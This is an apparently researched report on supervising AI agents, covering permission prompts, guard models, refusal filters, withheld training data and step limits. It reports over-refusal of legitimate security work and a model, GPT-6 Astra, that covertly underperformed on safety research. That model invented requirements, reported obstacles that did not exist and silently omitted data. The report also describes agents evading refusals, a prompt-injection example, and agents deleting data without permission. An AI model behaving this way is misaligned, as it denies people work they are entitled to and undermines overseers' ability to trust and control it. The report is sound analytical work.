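Users seem to avoid approval prompts more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same range, user interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be part of the explanation, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

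Anthropic's other evidence about harm comes from real sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A score of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking.

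The comparison included only sessions that had already been flagged, so these percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If 1% of manual sessions and 4% of automatic ones were flagged (invented numbers), then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about 63 manual ones and 96 automatic ones would contain serious harm, making automatic checking the more dangerous mode. This would be true whenever automatic sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

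The choice of mode could bias the comparison in the other direction. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so manual sessions may contain more work on live databases, where errors do more damage. The experiment with testers doesn't have this problem, because the guard and the people judged the same commands.

### What practitioners report about themselves

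Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, planned to read nothing and ship the code if it worked.

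These reports are hard to reconcile with a 97% approval rate and with testers who missed 86% of dangerous commands. People may overstate how carefully they read, and many respondents came from online communities interested in agents. But the survey helps explain when people pay attention. Three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The second answer supports the complaint that testers on somebody else's project weren't at their most careful.

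Salerno and colleagues also warn against learning permissions from past clicks. Software that stops asking about an action because the user always approves it may be treating tiredness as consent. A refusal is also ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was complying with the refusals or getting around them.

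### Better prompts

An action can look harmless by itself and still break the user's rules. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt showing only those details gives the user no reason to refuse.

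They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt contained | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
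| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a lot. Organising it may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Better prompts also took reviewers twice as long, and reviewers may have refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

This is an excellent tradeoff when half the requests are malicious, but it looks worse at realistic rates. If one request in 1,000 were malicious and people responded at the same rates as in the study, then over 100,000 requests, people shown the best prompt would stop about 31 more malicious requests than people shown the bare prompt. They would also refuse about 5,800 more legitimate requests and spend about 470 more hours. Each additional malicious request stopped would therefore take 15 hours and involve refusing about 190 legitimate requests.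 So detailed prompts make sense only for a small number of actions that somebody has already identified as risky.

Software can act on the same evidence without asking a person. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions itself, one agent carried out harmful effects in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104.

### The argument that approving actions makes people worse at it

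Mitchell and colleagues argue that tedious prompts are only part of the problem. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a person. An agent's user must follow many fast steps while doing their own work. Over time they lose touch with the work and approve whatever sounds fluent. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

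This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns older automation or chatbots, and the training loop at the end is a possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated in agents. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the argument within a single session, but doesn't show how skills change over months. The rising interruption rate among experienced users is some evidence against the argument.

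Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better tools won't solve the problem, since no interface fixes a long shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They therefore also recommend rotating reviewers, having people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the approval. Ordinary permission prompts don't meet that last condition, because the person approving the action is usually the one waiting for the result.

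### Where human review still helps

Choosing between a guard model and a person means deciding what each should review. Anthropic concludes from its data on experienced users that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in Claude Code, also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

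One option is to ask people to approve a plan, which replaces dozens of small decisions with a single one in language they can read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that users engage with plans, but not that they catch dangers, because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy. Plans also can't include what goes wrong later, such as the hidden instruction in the supplier's note. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

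Irreversible actions are another, and they are rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that stopped only for those would ask for approval less than once per 100 calls, which should remove most of the fatigue. But even fresh testers approved most dangerous commands, so the prompt would also need the kind of evidence that Hossain and colleagues supplied. Salerno and colleagues suggest stating in the prompt whether the user can undo the action. Nobody has yet tested this combination against a guard model on real work. Until somebody does, Anthropic's position is a sensible default. In March it called the guard "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action, and it still advises human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

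In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, compared with 69.2% who step in while it works. Checking afterwards suits code, which a team can test and revert. But Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests co-written with AI got fewer comments and faster approval than purely human ones, so code review may be getting less thorough. Checking afterwards doesn't help with an email that has already gone to a customer. In law or medicine, checking the result may also take as much expertise as producing it.

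People can also approve good actions that a model would block. In Yan's second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and passed the other ten to the participants: all seven cases of overreach and three actions that the task required. If the model had blocked all ten, the assistant would have completed 8 of its 11 required actions (73%). With people deciding, it completed 96.9%. But they also approved 46% of the overreach, so an action with serious consequences should probably stay blocked until someone other than the impatient user has looked at it.

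A company that keeps any of these checks can use Anthropic's method to test whether they work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, counting how many the reviewers catch, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could end up using the results to judge performance.

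## Refusals and withheld skills in the model itself

An airline can rewrite its own rules or switch to another guard model, but it has to accept the limits the developer set before selling access to the main model. Developers set these limits by training the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters that block certain requests or answers, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never gets good at the dangerous task.

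A trained refusal blocks legitimate work when an innocent request resembles a harmful one. Filters have the same weakness, but a filter is a separate program, so the developer can adjust it or lift it for some customers without retraining the model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a request) and passes on anything it flags for a further check. If the developer leaves material out of training, the agent does some jobs worse without refusing them, and the customer may never learn why.

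Refusals and withheld skills will seldom affect an agent that changes flights, but they constantly hinder security staff, who have to study malware and test for weaknesses, as attackers do.

### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers measure it by collecting requests they know to be legitimate and counting how many the model refuses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 such requests, all from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

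The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%), counting vague answers that avoided the question as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% for malware analysis. No model refused a request to analyse logs.

Requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. These rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so keyword matching could explain fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than its keywords did.

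Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed those phrases from the same tasks. The models may have learned to refuse such requests more often because attackers often claim to have permission.

The percentages are out of date because they come from 2024 models answering single messages. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals would hinder agents more than people, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request and may report a job as finished when it isn't. They didn't test this, and the argument is too strong, since coding agents often find another way to do a task after being blocked. But a security agent's instructions often do say that it has authorisation, which could make a refusal more likely.

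How often agents refuse ordinary tasks varies by model and can rise after earlier refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven open models on ordinary agent tasks. Six refused fewer than 1%, while Gemma4-4B refused 15.7%. After the researchers planted 20 refusals earlier in the session, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.8%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%. For some models, earlier refusals make later ones more likely, so a company may do better to start a fresh session than to argue with the agent.

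Some published over-refusal rates for agents may be too high. If an agent truthfully answers "my tool can't look that up", a judge that doesn't know which tools the agent has may count this as a bad refusal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), 336 of 1,024 test requests asked for something the tool didn't provide. When the researchers excluded those requests, the rate of refusals with a false reason fell to between 0% and 1.74%. The judge was a model from the same family as the agent, and one person had checked its decisions on 30 items.

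Training can also leave a model refusing too little once it has tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on harmful requests. With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share without tools, and its share rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them. So refusal training based mostly on conversations may protect less in an agent while still blocking some legitimate work.

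### The defenders' complaint

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security-research group, calls the work lost to refusals a "safety penalty". In its main example, from July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested with its guardrails removed broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), delayed the company's response. Talos adds that most organisations couldn't switch models during an attack, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

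This is a vendor's view, and one anecdote can't show how often it happens. Talos also goes too far in claiming that defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a more capable model in return. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, assisted with attacks without any pushback but was far behind the leading American models at those attacks. Defenders who accept restrictions may still get a more capable model, at least for the requests it accepts.

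Talos suggests that security teams audit their refusal rates and, where possible, automatically send refused requests to a second model that they control. That model would need its own safeguards, because it would receive the requests that another developer considered dangerous.

Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had used Claude daily for a couple of months to read and summarise about a dozen technology news sites. One day a filter on Claude Sonnet 5 stopped the task as possible cybersecurity work. The likely trigger was Claude's own inaccurate description of the site Hacker News as "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Correcting the description didn't help, because the filter assessed the entire conversation. Claude wouldn't even save the corrected file in that session, though the task ran normally in a new one.

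Loukides accepts that no filter can catch every danger without also stopping harmless work, but objects that users can't know where the limits are and that those limits can change overnight. Users can plan around an agent that they know won't do penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), but they can't build anything on a news summary that may fail at any time.

The argument is strong for companies that run agents unattended. But developers already publish the broad categories. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but not to do penetration testing, write exploits or scan compiled programs. Reading the news isn't in any of the forbidden categories, so a published list wouldn't have helped Loukides. A message naming the exact words that triggered the filter would have helped, though it would also show an attacker what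 to reword.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strict filters, and Mythos is offered to vetted organisations with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so the generally available models "block most cyber work". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it similarly acknowledged that extra security checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity" (quoted in Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026).

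When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. This is much better than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

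An average like that doesn't show who bears the loss. If 4% of sessions were security work and the filters stopped all of them, the average would be 4%, but a security team would have lost the new model entirely. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the filters conservative and that they were stricter than ideal.

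Anthropic has since loosened its filters. It expected those on Opus 5 to step in about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of tasks that triggered a filter on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, and that the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never stepped in there. In early tests, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and 60% fewer in cybersecurity, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

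Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If it is right, and people were making much the same requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks had prevented nothing. That would support the critics' complaint about the earlier filters and show that a developer can restore much of the lost usefulness without giving up protection.

Anthropic vets users who want to do work that its filters still block. Its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of access, and the company tested Claude Opus 5.5 with each tier's filters. In the test, CyScenarioBench, a model must plan and carry out attacks in several stages, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. The table combines the descriptions in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) with results from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber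 Defenders* (2026).

| Access | Additional work permitted | Attempts the filters stopped | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | None | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Specialized | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids | Not reported | 67.6% with no safeguards |

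Red Team users lost nothing measurable on these tasks. The 46 attempts stopped at the Defense tier don't measure lost usefulness, because the tasks are attacks, which that tier isn't supposed to permit. The test doesn't measure how often the Defense filters stop teams doing legitimate malware analysis.

Vetting resembles company sign-off, except that the supplier reviews the customer, and it has its own drawbacks. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, but Red Team reviews may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for that tier. A team that first applies during an attack may get its answer too late. Participants must also let Anthropic retain data to monitor for misuse, with some exceptions for organisations already approved for zero data retention.

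Customers can also benefit from the stronger model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot prompt the model for an exploit. This suits routine scanning of a company's own code, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model to answer questions about an unfamiliar attack.

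### Leaving the dangerous material out

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run and modify it, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. They can also remove its trained refusals. Leaving material out of training is harder to undo, because someone would have to teach the model that material.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing cyber-related data from its training text and from the environments where it practised tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

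The share of failed attempts doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But even without the removed data, K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor. The improvement probably came from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep, although some relevant material may also have been missed in the removal.

According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot meant to reduce the danger without harming general programming, and says the model kept its general coding skills. The 9.5-point gap can't confirm that, since the test covers only hacking. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, but that doesn't show whether the unrestricted version would have been better. Running both versions on ordinary coding tasks would test this directly.

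Anthropic had a similar experience with Opus 5, which it deliberately did not train on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 still found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of tests, almost level with the 80% of Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). But it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. That is close to what a developer would want, because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. Defenders do sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The two models also differ in other ways, so the missing training may not explain the whole gap in exploits.

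### When the model holds back without telling anyone

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing oddly poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on detecting sabotage by AI models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

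OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in their variable names, function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes how the gap changed as OpenAI excluded more runs.

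| Runs included | Gap between the framings |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 6 points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out runs where the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals explain little of the gap. Nearly all of it occurs in runs where the model's written reasoning contained some ethical doubt, usually with no stated decision to do less. This association doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with Astra being overcautious. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to hold back safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

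A researcher who gets an open refusal can use another model, apply for access or do the work by hand, but one who isn't told that the model held back may conclude that a promising method fails. In one case, Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, argued that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

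OpenAI also hadn't chosen this limit, whereas Anthropic had chosen Fable's filters. A company can announce a filter, correct it and exempt people from it, but it can't do any of that for a loss it doesn't know about. Companies can also hide the limits they choose. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users when a cybersecurity request went to the older model, but not when it downgraded some requests about advanced AI research. Anthropic estimated that the hidden downgrades affected about 0.03% of traffic. Bai reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called them "secret sabotage". To the user, that hidden limit would have looked much like Astra's unintended one.

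In OpenAI's records of its employees' everyday use, Astra openly refused 1.63% of safety and alignment requests. In another 0.25%, its reasoning showed that it had explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rate of hidden withholding may be higher, because OpenAI could count only cases where the model wrote the decision down. In the experiment, most of the gap remained after such runs were excluded.

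### Does safety training lower general ability?

A clean test would give safety training to one of two copies of a model and compare them on ordinary work. The available comparisons are narrower. OpenAI measured the gap between the two framings for Astra and found that it grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. In some tests, one of the automatic graders had given higher scores for quietly withholding skills than for openly refusing or finishing the work. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap to grow.

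OpenAI also looked at a dataset from another stage of training that made the model more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. When it subtracted the changes this dataset had made to the finished model, Astra completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. In further tests, the dataset didn't explain the behaviour by itself. Still, this is direct evidence that training can make a model overcautious and worse at legitimate work, and that this can be reversed.

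GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap on the same tasks, so training a model to avoid harm doesn't inevitably cause such a loss. Opus 5 also did better than any earlier Claude model in Anthropic's alignment audit while improving in general ability. That comparison is weaker evidence, because progress between generations could easily hide a loss of a few points.

All of this evidence comes from security work, AI research or broad comparisons between models, so a company with an ordinary agent can't use it to tell how much performance its own agent is losing. Counting refusals, as Talos recommends, would be a start but would miss what happened with Astra. OpenAI's researchers noticed that problem partly because another model finished the same work, so a company could run a sample of its tasks on two models and look for unexplained differences. The agent's own reports are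 a poor substitute for this comparison. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

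## Limits on how long and how widely an agent works alone

Caps on autonomy apply to an agent's work as a whole, limiting how many steps it can take before a person reviews them or which systems it can reach. The main argument for them is that small errors add up over a long task.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing *N* steps without an error is 0.99ᴺ. That is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

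Now suppose a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps and has the agent redo any block in which they spot an error. If the reviewer spots every error, every task ends clean, and the agent takes about 111 steps on average instead of 100. Real reviewers miss some errors. Let *q* be the chance that a block is clean (0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%) and *d* the chance that the reviewer spots a faulty one. The chance that an accepted block is clean is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)), and the chance that the whole task ends clean is the tenth power of this.

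| Share of faulty blocks the reviewer spots | 100-step tasks that end clean |
| --- | --- |
| 0% (no checkpoint) | 37% |
| 13.6% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Spotting a faulty block of work is a different task, but the row shows how little a checkpoint adds when approval fatigue or a poor prompt leaves the reviewer inattentive.

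A single review at the end can be a better choice than ten checkpoints. If the reviewer still spots 80% of faulty results, 74% of tasks end without errors, compared with 81% for ten checkpoints. The agent has to do the whole task about twice on average, but the reviewer does two long reviews instead of eleven short ones. An agent's steps usually cost less than a person's time, so frequent checkpoints make sense mainly when an error would do damage before the end.

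### What happens after a mistake

This arithmetic treats every error as fatal, but agents fix some of their own errors. A coding agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again. If an agent repaired nine errors in ten, 99% reliability per step would be as good as 99.9%, and about 90% of its 100-step tasks would end with no unrepaired errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

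In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from mistakes. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each of 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They counted only steps that led away from a solution, which excluded slips such as a quickly corrected typo. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. If agents in the example recovered at that rate, 56% of the 100-step tasks would succeed instead of 37%. Recovery therefore weakens the argument for caps but doesn't defeat it, although the newest models may recover more often than the mix in the study.

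Recovery also depended on the kind of work. Software agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because the environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents operating a computer more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival game, similarly found that most agents eventually got past explicit errors (one model only after 468 rejections of the same kind) but dropped details that no error message flagged. The airline's booking system gives no error message for a forbidden cancellation, so the agent has little chance of noticing that mistake.

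An agent's unnoticed mistake tends to cause later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an agent stores wrong information early on, such as a mistaken ID, and then reuses it as if it were correct. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than the independent model predicts, and attributed this to clustered errors. Clustering alone probably can't explain it. If the per-step success rate averages 99% over all steps, and one error makes the next step 12 times likelier to be wrong, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. About 40% of 100-step runs would then contain no error, slightly more than if errors were independent. Later steps may instead be harder because the agent has more to keep track of.

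In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude follow a written protocol to review 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An early reviewer who read that evidence could have caught many of these errors.

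Sending the agent back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The table above is too optimistic because it treats each redone block as a fresh attempt. A reviewer has to tell the agent what was wrong as well as send the work back.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the task as solved.

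Automated reviewers may not be reliable enough to replace people at the checkpoints. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long agent runs, and even the best found it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small model trained for the job did better. When it chose the best of several attempts by the same agent, success on one set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts does not restrict the agent's autonomy, but it works only where the agent can try several times without real-world effects.

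### Step limits in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how much autonomy companies allow agents. It draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. It found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and almost half take fewer than five.

The 68% is based on only 60 responses, because Pan and colleagues kept just the 86 of 306 systems that were in production or pilot use, and not every remaining respondent answered the question about steps. With so few responses, sampling error alone could move the figure by about 12 points either way.

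The sample was not random either. Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at an agent summit and an online course run from Berkeley, at an industry meetup, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. For the interviews, they started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. They warn that respondents probably skew towards their own contacts. The data were collected between April and November 2025, and the results are more representative of well-connected builders in that year than of companies in general.

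The limits are clearer from the interviews than from the survey. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows, in which the builders set the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each step. Another agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Just one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with automatic tests, which give the agent the feedback it needs to recover from mistakes.

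These teams said they were deliberately giving up capability to make their agents reliable, which counts against the idea that lawyers impose most of the limits. When asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. But the respondents were mostly technical staff, and compliance officers might have answered quite differently. In five of the 20 cases, the security and compliance requirements of older systems had restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

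Defenders often go further and claim that limits lead companies to use agents more, because companies won't deploy what they can't trust. In the interviews, teams described constraints as the way they got unreliable agents into production, which fits this claim. But Pan and colleagues did not measure whether limits raise use. Their main results cover only deployed systems, so they can't show how many capped agents failed to attract users or how many uncapped ones would have succeeded. A company could test the claim by randomly assigning departments a capped or uncapped agent and comparing how much each group uses it after a few months. OpenClaw's popularity shows that at least some people adopt an agent with few limits.

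### Finding the cheapest oversight that is good enough

A ten-step cap is the same for easy and difficult work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) of Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI, propose a five-step method for putting review where the agent is weakest.

1. The company defines what a successful case looks like and sets a reliability target.
2. It runs the agent alone on representative cases, and records whether each result was right and how confident the agent was.
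3. It works out how reliable the agent and its reviewers would be together under different oversight policies, and what each policy would cost. One policy might send every result with a stated confidence below 80% to a person.
4. It chooses the cheapest policy that meets the target with some margin.
5. It fixes that policy and tests it on new cases. The policy passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval is still at or above the target.

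The paper's example is a hospital audit in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half to choose the policy and half to test it, with a target of 76%. They assumed a clinician would get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

The combined reliability of the agent and clinician is *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *c* is the share of results accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the clinician's success rate. For Claude Sonnet 5, this gives 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4, and its third row is calculated from the other figures.

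| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when working alone (first half of cases) | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accepted results that were right | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability of agent and clinician together | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest clinician success rate at which the policy passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

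GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits. Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong, so fewer reviews catch more of its errors. An ordinary benchmark would not show this difference, which affects how much autonomy each agent can safely have.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that clinicians are right on 90% of the cases they review. If they were right on only 75%, Sonnet 5's policy would still pass but GPT-5.4's would fail. Reviewers also get the cases the agent was least sure of, which may be the hardest. People did badly at approving commands, so a company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such a figure.

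The amount of human review also rises steeply with the target. At 76%, most of the systems could handle more than half of the audits alone. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician, which leaves the agent with little to do except write first drafts. Since 76% is a low target for a medical audit, a hospital that wanted more might reasonably decide against using an agent.

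The method is simplest when a person can check the result before anyone acts on it, as in an audit. An airline can't usefully review a cancellation after the seat has gone to someone else. For limits that take effect while the agent is working, Chatrath and colleagues propose that the company run each policy live or in simulation, because the agent's later steps depend on what the reviewer does. Comparing many policies this way takes much more work.

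### Three accidents in 2026

In late February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the AI agent OpenClaw when it began mass-deleting emails from her inbox. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting". She messaged it to stop, but couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

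Yue's limit existed only as an instruction to the model, so no software made the agent wait for her answer. An instruction can also get lost during a long task. *The Horizon Gap* explains that when software shortens an agent's history to save space, it may drop safety constraints that haven't come up yet. Yue also had no way to stop the agent remotely without its cooperation.

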